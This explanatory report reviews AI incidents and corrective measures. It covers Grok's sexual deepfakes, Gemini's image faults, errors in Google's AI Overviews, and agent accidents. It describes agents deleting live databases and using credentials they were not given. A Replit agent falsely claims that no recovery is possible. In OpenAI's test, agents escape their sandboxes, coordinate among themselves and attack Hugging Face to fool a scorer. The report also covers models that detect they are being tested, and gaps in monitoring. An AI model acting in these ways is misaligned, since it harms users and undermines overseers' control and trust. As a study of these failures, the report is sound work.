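Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned Grok in January. Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opened an investigation into X that could lead to a fine of up to £18 million or a tenth of the company's global revenue, whichever is greater (Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026)). This first wave of bans and investigations quickly had some effect, prompting the restriction to paying users.

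The formal cases have moved much more slowly. In early June, investigations were still open in Britain, the European Union and California, according to InternetUA's *Порушення закону* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of *Financial Times* reporting. By December the European Commission still hadn't decided its case under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create.

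Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, even though X had built the chatbot into its platform. In one report, X classified the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". A platform that can leave a product out of its own risk assessment can formally comply without examining its most dangerous feature. Vergnolle published this analysis in the same week that an EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect, and questioned whether Europe needs new rules more than it needs to enforce the old ones.

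Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* that Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, sued after users made sexualised images of her, and that she asked the High Court in July to order permanent safeguards in Grok.

On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies over sexualized images, including xAI under its new name, SpaceX Super Intelligence. Virginia alleges that limiting the tool to paying users "simply made that generation profitable" (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). It also alleges that X misled the public in January, because users could still make the images through Grok's separate app and website. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation.

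Virginia also uses Grok's published prompts as evidence. In them, xAI told Grok to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" didn't necessarily mean that a person was underage. If xAI hadn't published the prompts, the state might have had to wait for a court to make the company hand them over. But other companies may conclude that publishing prompts is legally risky.

### Why it kept happening

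Weak control over changes explains the February, May and July prompt failures well. It doesn't explain Grok 4's searches or the undressed photos, because those came from products xAI deliberately released.

It also doesn't explain a failure in July 2026, when users discovered that Grok Build, a tool for programmers, could upload their whole working folder to xAI's cloud storage. One user reported that it had uploaded private access keys, a password database and family photos. xAI had switched data retention on by default for most users of the early version. It then disabled the uploads, promised to delete the data and published the tool's code. Willison welcomed the release but noted that the code came as a single version with no history, so outsiders couldn't see how the upload feature had developed.

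More testing would have caught some of the failures. 80,000 Hours reports that xAI released Grok 4 within about a week of finishing its training and published no safety results until August. Those results included tests by outside evaluators such as the British government. Asking the model a few dozen political questions would probably have revealed that it was searching for Musk's views. The July posts should also have been easy to catch. If one reply in eleven to a provocative thread is hateful, 20 test provocations have an 85% chance of producing at least one hateful reply. xAI could have run automatic tests on the live @grok account within minutes of every update. More testing would have added little for the images, since managers already knew the risk.

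Replying publicly on X made the problem worse. Some users try hard to break any chatbot that answers in public, and one account that helped spread the name "MechaHitler" had been posting for years about getting Tay back. Even the sturdier model in the invented example, which gives a hateful reply one time in 10,000, would have a 63% chance of giving at least one if 10,000 people provoked it. Grok's failures are also easier to see, which makes it look worse than chatbots that fail in private. But xAI chose to put Grok on X and let it draw on what people post there, so it needed stronger safeguards than its competitors, and its safeguards were apparently weaker.

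Musk's preferences are probably the main reason Grok kept failing. No public evidence proves that he ordered the February or May edits, and Mowshowitz argues convincingly that Musk would have prevented the MechaHitler posts had he foreseen them. But he kept pressing for changes to Grok's politics. When Grok suggested that same week that Trump and misinformation could threaten Western civilisation, Musk apologised to a user and promised to fix it in the morning.

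Musk also wanted Grok to be more popular. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* reports that he championed "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spend with the chatbot, and that staff trained Grok for sexual conversations. For most of 2025, according to the paper's sources, xAI's safety team had two or three people, while competitors had several dozen. A former employee told The Verge that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", and that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship (The Decoder). Former employees may have grievances, but the small size of the safety team fits their account.

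The looser approach may also have made Grok more popular. Early in 2026, while regulators were investigating the images, Grok ranked sixth among free apps in Apple's US App Store, far higher than in December.

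## Did Google's corrections to image generation and search answers hold?

xAI kept Grok's image tool running while it added restrictions. Google had been more cautious in February 2024, when its Gemini chatbot drew historically false pictures of people. It switched that feature off for about six months. But in May 2024, when its search engine suggested using glue to keep cheese on a pizza, the company left the feature on and corrected it in use. The first correction seems to have held better than the second, although Google's later image tools had a nearly opposite problem.

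### Two faults in Gemini's pictures

AllSides' *Google apologizes for 'missing the mark' after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis* (2024) reports that three weeks after Google let the Gemini app generate images of people, users found that it showed the US Founding Fathers and Nazi-era German soldiers as people of colour. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reports that Google stopped the app from generating images of people that Thursday. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), published the next day, Google senior vice president Raghavan named two faults.

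The first fault was that Google's tuning of Gemini "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range" of people. Google had tuned it to show a range because the company has users all over the world, and someone who asks for a picture of football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity.

Raghavan didn't describe the tuning, but an invented rule shows how it could go wrong. Suppose a developer tells the system to vary people's ethnicity unless the user specifies one. The rule works for "a football team", and it doesn't alter "a white veterinarian with a dog". But "German soldiers in 1943" contains no word for ethnicity, so the system varies it, even though the country and date largely determine what it should be.

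The second fault was that the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. In both cases Google had applied a sensible precaution too widely. The repair needs care because the same tuning was also meant to prevent violent images, sexual images and pictures of real people, and loosening it too much will let those through.

Google promised "extensive testing" before it turned the feature back on. Raghavan explicitly declined to promise that Gemini would stop producing embarrassing or offensive results. He promised only that Google would act when it found a problem. This was honest, but it gave outsiders few commitments to hold the company to.

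Google began letting Gemini generate images of people again in late August 2024, using a new model, Imagen 3, in place of Imagen 2. According to Google's *New in Gemini*, paying subscribers got the feature first, starting in English, and Google still didn't allow photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, any pictures of minors, or very violent or sexual scenes. The company said it had improved its test sets and red-teamed the feature, but it published no results, so outsiders couldn't tell how often the new model got historical prompts wrong.

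### The opposite fault

Google seems to have had no second scandal over images of historical figures. This is only weak evidence that the repair worked, because Google has changed the underlying technology several times since. *Nano Banana 2* (Raisinghani, 2026) lists three newer image models: Nano Banana in August 2025, Nano Banana Pro that November, and Nano Banana 2 in February 2026.

The best-documented complaint about these models is that they refuse too few requests. *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader* (Chomnalez and Rubinson, 2025) reports that NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked Nano Banana Pro for images supporting 30 false claims about politicians, public health and well-known brands, and the model produced all 30. Thirty prompts are a small sample, but a model that refused even one such prompt in ten would have only a 4% chance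 of refusing none of them (0.9³⁰).

Users have also complained of too much caution. In *Nano Banana Pro*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user in the lingerie and sleepwear trade wrote that the model kept blocking ordinary product pictures. One customer's complaint doesn't show how common this is. A model can be too strict about nightwear and also too lax about politics, since different filters may handle the two.

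### How a joke became advice

AI Overviews are summaries that Google puts above its ordinary search results. Google announced in May 2024 that everyone in the United States would get them, and users soon shared absurd examples. Liz Reid, the head of search, explained the errors in Google's *AI Overviews*. The search engine finds relevant pages, and a customised language model summarises them. Reid argued that overviews therefore rarely contain invented information, and that most errors occur because the system misreads the question, misreads a page, or has too little good material.

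The most famous question was "How many rocks should I eat?" Almost nobody had asked it before, and hardly any serious pages discuss it, a situation Reid called a "data void". But a maker of geological software had republished a satirical article about it on its website. The search engine found that article, and the model summarised it accurately.

The glue suggestion came from a discussion forum. Someone who finds a joke in a list of links can see that it's a forum post and judge it accordingly. A summary in the search engine's neutral tone removes most of the clues to the joke's source.

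Google had tested the feature before launch with red-teaming, samples of typical queries and a trial on part of its search traffic, but typical queries wouldn't include one about eating rocks. Reid also pointed out that some of the worst examples were fake, including supposed overviews about smoking while pregnant and leaving dogs in cars.

Google made more than a dozen changes, including these:

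1. Better detection of nonsensical queries, which shouldn't get an overview.
2. Less use of satire and humour.
3. Less use of content written by ordinary users where it could give misleading advice.
4. Fewer overviews on queries where they had proved less helpful.
5. Tighter conditions for showing overviews on health questions.

Reid wrote that Google looks for changes that help with broad sets of queries rather than simply "fix" them one by one. She also reported that overviews broke Google's content policy on fewer than one in 7 million different queries. That figure isn't an error rate, because the policy covers harmful, obscene and similar material, and an overview can be wrong without breaking it.

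### Did the limits last?

The limit on user-written content seems to have lasted. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) collected 7,583 overviews from 55,393 popular searches in March and April 2026. Social networks, forums and video sites supplied 14.2% of the links in the overviews, compared with 49.9% of the links on the first page of results. Reddit supplied under 1% of the overview links. There is no matching figure from May 2024, so the study can't show how much Google changed.

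Google's limit on AI Overviews for nonsense queries has weakened, or at least changed. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos*, found in October that overviews often appear when Google can't match a query to any page. Some include a note that the user's message "might have been a typo or random keyboard input". This is much better than inventing an answer, but Google said in 2024 that such queries shouldn't get an overview.

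Data voids are still a weakness that people can exploit. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the FBI says an Oregon man used manipulated overviews to convince women that he was a professional American football player. He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of victims. Few honest pages discuss an obscure person, so a few planted ones can determine the summary. If the allegation is true, this is a recurrence of the same cause, with a fraudster's pages in place of the satire. Overviews also support some conspiracy theories, according to *Google’s AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, 2026).

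### How often overviews are wrong

The largest recent studies measure different things. Xu and colleagues checked whether the cited pages supported each claim in an overview. Oumi, an AI startup working for the *New York Times*, also checked whether overviews answered factual questions correctly. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes Oumi's two rounds of testing. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared overviews with featured snippets, the older boxes that quote an answer from a web page.

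| Study | Searches | Failure measured | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 1,508 on baby care and pregnancy | Overview and snippet on the same page inconsistent | 33% |
| Oumi, October 2025 | Drawn from 4,326 factual questions | Wrong answer | 15% |
| Oumi, February 2026 | The same question set | Wrong answer | 9% |
| Xu and colleagues | 55,393 popular searches | Claim unsupported by the cited pages | 11.0% |

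Google called the Oumi study seriously flawed. The study's questions come from SimpleQA, a test OpenAI built from questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, so they are harder than ordinary searches, and some of the official answers are mistaken. These problems are good reasons to doubt that 9% of everyday overviews are wrong, but they cast less doubt on the improvement, since both rounds used the same test. Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3 between rounds, so a better model probably explains much of the gain.

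The answers improved, but their sources got worse. *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) compares the 158 questions that produced usable data in both rounds. Overviews that were correct but contained at least one unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%. Reid had defended the design by saying that overviews show only what top web results back up.

In Oumi's second round, a third of all claims were unsupported, compared with 11.0% in Xu and colleagues' study. The gap is probably partly due to method, because Oumi compared claims only with the passages that overviews linked to, while Xu and colleagues used the full text of the cited pages. However, Xu and colleagues couldn't read social media posts. If those posts supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share in their study would fall to about 5.3%. Cited pages directly contradicted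 only 2.7% of claims.

None of these measures of support would have caught the advice to eat rocks, because that overview matched its source. Catching that kind of error requires judging the sources too. Xu and colleagues found that the sites cited in overviews had a higher average credibility score than the first page of results as a whole, though a slightly lower one than the top result alone.

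### The liver tests

On 2 January 2026 the Guardian published an investigation into health answers in Google's AI Overviews. Its *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026) describes an overview that told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Experts quoted in Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm* said this is the opposite of what doctors should recommend. Other overviews gave normal ranges for liver tests without allowing for age, sex or ethnicity, so a seriously ill person could conclude that they were healthy. Google first replied that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots and that the overviews linked to reputable sources (Briefly's *Google AI Overviews put people at risk of harm*).

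Within days, Google removed overviews for two of the queries. TechBriefly's *Google removes AI Overviews from medical queries* (2026) gives them as "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about "liver function tests". But the Guardian found that slightly reworded versions could still bring up an overview, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*. Google said it doesn't comment on individual removals and works on broad improvements (Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation* (2026)). It may well have been working on broad improvements, but the fix outsiders could see was for individual queries, and Reid had said Google doesn't work that way.

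If people asked about liver results in 40 equally common ways, blocking two of those phrasings would leave 95% of the searches unchanged.

The Guardian looked for bad answers, so its cases don't give an error rate. Xu and colleagues found that cited pages supported 94.8% of claims in health overviews, the highest share of any topic. This suggests that Google does take more care with health answers, but the sample included only 74 health overviews. A claim about a liver test can also match its source and still mislead by leaving out the patient's age.

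Warnings could limit the damage, but Hu and colleagues found safety cues in only 11% of overviews on baby care and pregnancy, though some of those questions presumably needed none. Gregory, in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, reports that Google also didn't make its safety warnings prominent enough. The harm is hard to count, because someone who misreads a blood test may never connect the mistake with a search. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, points out that no record of such harm exists outside the platform.

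### A court order in Munich

Google was also slow to correct at least one false AI Overview after a direct complaint. According to So's *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (2026), Google's system had confused two Munich publishers with disreputable companies and linked them to scams. The publishers sent a cease-and-desist letter, but Google didn't correct the answers (Tech Newsday's *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews* (2026)).

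On 28 May 2026 a German regional court granted an interim injunction against Google and held it directly liable for its AI Overviews (Vetrugno, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, 2026). Google argued that people can check an overview for themselves. The court rejected this argument because an overview is new text, unlike a list of links with quotations (The Decoder, *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). Google planned to appeal.

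### Switching off or filtering

Google withdrew the image feature but filtered search overviews while they were live. The image failures have had fewer known repeats, though the comparison isn't entirely fair. More than 2 billion people see overviews, and they can ask about anything. The image fault came largely from one tuning choice, while search errors have many causes. A misleading blood test range is also harder to spot than a picture of a Black Founding Father.

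Even so, withdrawal had the advantage of letting Google test a whole class of prompts before exposing anyone to the new version, whereas a live filter is often corrected only after someone reports a bad answer. Withdrawal would also have been easier for users in search than in image generation. They got nothing in its place when Google stopped Gemini from drawing people, but without overviews they would still have had the ordinary results, much as OpenAI's users still had an earlier GPT-4o after its rollback. Google nevertheless made clear in May 2024 that it would keep overviews (Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews staying*), and Reid cited higher user satisfaction in their favour.

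Google could have chosen something in between, such as removing overviews from every question about reading medical test results until it had tested those overviews. It already aims to show none on hard news. Removing the medical overviews would have removed many correct answers along with the bad ones.

Withdrawing one product doesn't ensure that the next is tested better, though. In the summer of 2026 Google added Nano Banana 2 to Google Earth, which journalists and researchers use to check where pictures were taken. Users could make realistic but false images of real places, and within a day some had made misleading and harmful ones, according to the OECD's *Google Withdraws AI Image Generator from Google Earth After Misinformation Concerns* (2026). Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026) reports Google's defence that the images carried watermarks and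 weren't visible to others in the main version of Google Earth. Google withdrew the tool a day after its release, much faster than in 2024, and said it was working on "stronger guardrails". But people who check images for a living saw the danger immediately, and Google could have asked them before the launch.

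## Did AI agents keep overstepping after public accidents?

AI agents have kept overstepping since a widely reported deletion in July 2025. A much larger incident came a year later, when some of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers. Google took a day to withdraw its satellite image editor, which stopped people from making more false pictures with it. Withdrawing an agent also prevents further accidents, but it doesn't restore a database the agent has already deleted. The most dependable fixes so far limit what an agent can damage, while efforts to train agents out of overstepping have had mixed results.

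A chatbot's bad advice usually does no harm until somebody follows it, but an agent's commands are carried out automatically. The model receives a task and writes a command, software runs it, and the model uses the result to write the next one. This loop can run for hours without anyone reading along, so a wrong step takes effect at once and later steps build on it. The harm depends largely on which passwords and access keys the agent can reach, because most computer systems will run any command that comes with a valid password or key.

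### The Replit deletion

Replit's AI agent builds software from users' descriptions. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, spent nine days building an app with it. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent then deleted the app's live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing was to change. According to SaaStr, he had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters.

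The agent ran the destructive commands after some of its database queries came back empty. It then falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that he couldn't restore one. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and recovered his data, as the software blogger Vanlightly recounts. The Stack called the affair a storm in a teacup and suggested that Lemkin should have read the manual. But false advice about recovery is a serious fault in itself, because a less persistent user might have given up on data that still existed.

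Replit's basic design fault was using a single database for both testing and live customers. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible", according to NDTV. Within days the company had begun separating the testing and live databases. It also promised a planning-only mode, in which users could discuss changes without the agent making any, and gave the agent access to Replit's documentation so that it would have information about backups.

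Replit kept both of its main promises. According to its 2026 documentation, every published app gets a production database separate from the development one, and the software company Tessl reported that the read-only planning mode had arrived. The separation is the stronger change because it protects live data even when the agent ignores its instructions. Planning mode helps only while it is switched on, and SaaStr pointed out that it still didn't let users enforce a code freeze.

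### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Replit could protect only its own customers. Days after Lemkin's accident, Google's coding agent Gemini CLI deleted the files of a user who was trying it out, according to Vanlightly. The most similar later case came on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. Crane gives the founder's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

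PocketOS was using Cursor, a programming tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. The agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when it hit a credential problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It used an access key it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the key to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete live data.

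The deletion took nine seconds and appeared to erase the backups too. Crane restored a three-month-old copy. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had their bookings, and Crane spent the day reconstructing the records from payments, calendars and emails.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent confessed to violating every principle it had been given. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that a model generates such a confession from its training and the conversation, so it isn't evidence that the agent understood what it had done. But the confession quoted a rule against destructive commands, which suggests that the rule was in the agent's instructions and didn't stop it. Crane concluded that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing".

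Railway recovered the data after Crane wrote this account, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Crane had complained that every Railway key gave full access. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replied that narrower keys existed, but conceded that the company's process for creating keys hadn't made the choice obvious.

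Railway already gave customers who deleted a volume on its website 48 hours to undo it, and Abdelwahab had described this delay in a technical post. But the agent's request was sent by a program, and such requests took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the delay to those requests and to the backups.

Giving owners time to undo deletions can save more databases than reducing agents' errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents wrongly delete 20 live databases a year and the owners notice within 48 hours in 19 of those cases. Halving the agents' error rate would save ten databases, while a 48-hour undo period would save 19.

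The outcome was the same as at Replit, and the causes overlapped. Both agents could reach live data that their work didn't require. At Replit, the test and live versions shared a database. PocketOS had separated them but left a key to the live database where the agent could find it, so Replit's fix wouldn't have been enough. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, wrote that it "1000% shouldn't be possible", a reaction much like Masad's nine months earlier.

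Planning modes have also failed. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which Cursor's agent kept running commands after a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING." A member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in the planning mode, which was supposed to prevent this.

### How OpenAI scores destructive actions

AI developers also test for this kind of accident before release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published the day before PocketOS lost its database, describes training agents to undo their own changes after a long session while leaving the user's work alone. In one test, OpenAI puts a user's changes and data in the agent's workspace and checks whether the agent can finish its task without overwriting them. GPT-5.5 did better on this test than earlier models.

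In July, OpenAI published these scores for GPT-5.5 and the three GPT-5.6 models. Terra and Luna are cheaper than Sol.

| Model | Left the user's data alone | Left it alone and did the task correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

The second measure matters because an agent that did nothing would score perfectly on the first. If the scores are shares of test tasks, Sol damaged the user's data in 17% of them and GPT-5.5 in 12%. When they left the data alone, Sol completed 53% of the tasks correctly and GPT-5.5 50%.

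The comparison may be somewhat unfair to Sol. OpenAI had tested and released earlier models with extra instructions to be careful, so GPT-5.5's score presumably benefited from them. For GPT-5.6, the company replaced these instructions with training, partly so that the model could work more independently. An advantage of training is that the model stays careful when another company, such as Cursor, writes the system prompt. But the score still fell, and the test doesn't seem to cover agents that search for keys to a live system.

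OpenAI also compared how often Sol and GPT-5.5 went beyond what users wanted. It applied the simulation method it uses on ChatGPT conversations to its staff's coding sessions, and graded the results for severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or switching off a monitoring system. Sol took such actions more often than GPT-5.5, though OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low.

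One user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. When Sol couldn't find them, it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking, and later acknowledged that some work might be lost. In another session, Sol searched for stored credentials and copied them to a different machine to keep a job running. Similarly, the agent at PocketOS found a key and used it without permission.

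OpenAI thinks the behaviour comes from eagerness to finish the task and a tendency to assume that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed. System prompts that stress persistence can make it worse. This is awkward for developers because customers pay for agents that don't give up easily.

A low rate can still produce many accidents. In April, OpenAI had put the level 3 rate at 0.01% for both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, on a slightly different scale. At that rate, agents would take about 100 level 3 actions in a million turns. OpenAI advises users to supervise the model's work, particularly in long sessions.

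### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 scores on 9 July 2026. The evening before, agents in one of its own tests had started leaving each other messages. The best independent account of what followed is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at the safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and had access to more than a thousand transcripts. They took no payment, but OpenAI could redact non-public information.

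The test, ExploitGym, measures hacking ability by having each agent use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, running on models including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unusually persistent internal model. Each agent was supposed to work in a sandbox, a virtual computer cut off from the internet and the other agents.

The sandboxes weren't completely sealed, because agents could still fetch software packages from a store on OpenAI's network. Some agents found they could use the store as a message board, and flaws in it gave them a way onto the internet. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

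OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data.

Impossible tasks seem to have caused much of this. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident.

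Accounts of the agents' motive have changed. OpenAI (2026) initially announced on 21 July that the agents had broken in to get the test's solutions. But Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a shorter summary of the investigation, notes that the agents had found a general way to produce the hidden codes within four hours. From a published paper about the test, they had inferred that the scorer would also check how they got the codes. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

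In fact, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack didn't improve the agents' scores. OpenAI acknowledges this in its August account but still calls looking up solutions a primary driver. The difference matters for the fix because securing the answers better wouldn't deter an agent that already has them and is trying to make its cheating look legitimate.

Some agents called the attack unethical in their reasoning and left. But at its height, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board joined in, even though their reasoning often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. One agent stopped because it had no authorisation, then resumed when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

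A rare failure matters more when agents can share what they learn. If 20,000 agents work separately and each has a one in 10,000 chance of escaping its sandbox, the chance that at least one escapes is about 86%, but on average only two do. If the first to escape can tell the others how, hundreds may follow. Testing a single agent alone would not reveal this effect.

### Missed warnings

OpenAI had described the test environment as "highly isolated", and had deliberately left off the safeguards it uses in released products. Switching off refusals makes sense in a hacking test, because the test can't measure the ability of a model that refuses to hack. Monitoring the agents wouldn't have caused that problem. OpenAI already monitored most of its internal coding agents by having other models read their reasoning, but it hadn't done this in the hacking test.

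OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably a little generous, since the company improved its detection of this specific behaviour afterwards. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software around the public ChatGPT could cut the tendency to attack infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold.

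There had been earlier signs. An agent in training left a note for other agents on 12 May, and an internal team noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access later that month. On 4 July, heavy use by agents crashed the package store. The security team blocked one route, rebuilt the store and let the tests resume, but the leaders responsible didn't know about the message board or its significance. Agents had a new message board running by 8 July.

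An earlier internal OpenAI model had also broken out of a sandbox, according to the company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI had told the model to post some results only on Slack. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted the results publicly on GitHub, as the task's instructions suggested. OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from its failures, added a monitor that follows a whole session, and then restored limited access.

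That was a sensible response, but it covered only everyday use of the model by staff. OpenAI published the account on 20 July, the same day its investigators connected the suspicious activity on its network with Hugging Face. It wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access. This may have been true of that model, but agents elsewhere in the company had spent the previous two weeks getting around their safeguards. OpenAI had repeated its mistake by trusting a sandbox to hold a persistent model after seeing one escape.

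### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI shut down the internal model most responsible and restricted access to it. The company also paused some of its advanced training for two weeks, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. It has since cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

The company also changed its rules for later models:

1. It monitors the reasoning of every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations.
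2. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.
3. Sandboxes for riskier work have stronger barriers between them and the internet.
4. Training rewards agents for stopping safely, or asking for help, when a task is broken or impossible.
5. Agents also practise distrusting instructions from others who have no authority over them.

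The 30-minute rule is the most promising of these because it makes stopping the default. In the earlier cases at Microsoft and OpenAI, people had noticed something wrong, but nothing required anyone to act. The rule still works only if the monitor raises an alert, and METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that outside testers found several gaps in the monitoring OpenAI was using in July.

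OpenAI also let outsiders investigate, which was new compared with the earlier postmortems. But its agreement with them excluded the quality of its safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. Separate tests of OpenAI's monitoring covered only part of what was excluded. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants the companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate or review the worst ones.

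### A measured decline at Anthropic

Anthropic's figures are the clearest sign of improvement. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports tests in a sandbox Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, which was released in November 2026.

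Mythos 5.2 more often writes that it suspects it is being tested than other recent Claude models do. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version considered whether it was being tested in 96% of cases in one of the institute's tests.

Some of the improvement is probably real, though suspicion of being tested could in principle account for all of it. If Mythos 5.2 behaved perfectly whenever it suspected a test and as badly as Mythos 5 whenever it didn't, it would have to suspect a test in 92% of scenarios to score 3.1% (39% × 0.08). That is an extreme assumption, and Opus 5.5's results are evidence against it, since that model scored almost as well while voicing suspicion less often.

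OpenAI reported that serious flags fell by half for GPT-6 Astra. That is a much smaller drop, but it came from simulated real work, which should be harder for a model to recognise as a test.

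## Which lessons became standing practice or law?

OpenAI has learned several lessons from its failures and applied them to later models, mainly by testing more kinds of behaviour before release. Its most demanding promise was to stop a launch over bad behaviour. It stopped one in September 2026, then released another model with a related fault seven weeks later. New laws require AI companies to report some serious incidents, but they probably wouldn't have covered the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users.

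### The ten promises of May 2025

OpenAI has kept four of the ten promises in its postmortem of 2 May 2025 and partly kept another four. Outsiders can't tell whether it has kept the other two.

| Promise | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test for sycophancy before release | Partly kept | Scores in the GPT-5 card, none in the cards of May, July and September 2026 |
| 2. Approve a model's behaviour before each launch | Partly kept | A safety review before each stage, but no published decisions about a model's manner |
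| 3. Block launches over behaviour | Partly kept | GPT-6.1 Astra cancelled, GPT-6.2 Astra released with a related fault |
| 4. Offer opt-in "alpha" tests | Unknown | Staged releases, which aren't the same thing |
| 5. Give hands-on testing more weight | Unknown | No insider's account of testers prevailing over good scores |
| 6. Improve offline and A/B tests | Kept | Simulated users, forecasts from real conversations, live checks for harmful answers |
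| 7. Test whether models follow the Model Spec | Kept | Published compliance rates |
| 8. Announce even subtle updates | Kept, as far as outsiders can tell | Notice of GPT-5's warmer manner |
| 9. Explain known limitations | Partly kept | Long cards for major models, little for small updates |
| 10. Treat personal advice as a safety matter | Kept | Standard tests for emotional reliance and mental health |

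Whether OpenAI kept its promise of alpha tests is hard to check, because it promised them only "in some cases". It released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations a few days before ordinary subscribers. A staged release like this limits the damage if something goes wrong, but the first customers get a finished product, whereas volunteers in an alpha test can complain while the company is still willing to change the model.

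Hands-on testing is just as hard to judge from outside, and the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 raised doubts about it. *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, contrasts the model's excellent benchmark scores with the reactions of well-known users. Eight minutes after the launch, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer called the model basically unusable. Ethan Mollick, a professor who is usually patient with new models, found it very unstable and odd.

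OpenAI's testers may have had the same impression and been overruled again, or they may have missed what others noticed almost at once. They may also have thought that better scores and a 20% lower price made up for it. A few prominent users aren't a representative sample, but OpenAI also had good scores and an uneasy feeling before it launched the flattering GPT-4o.

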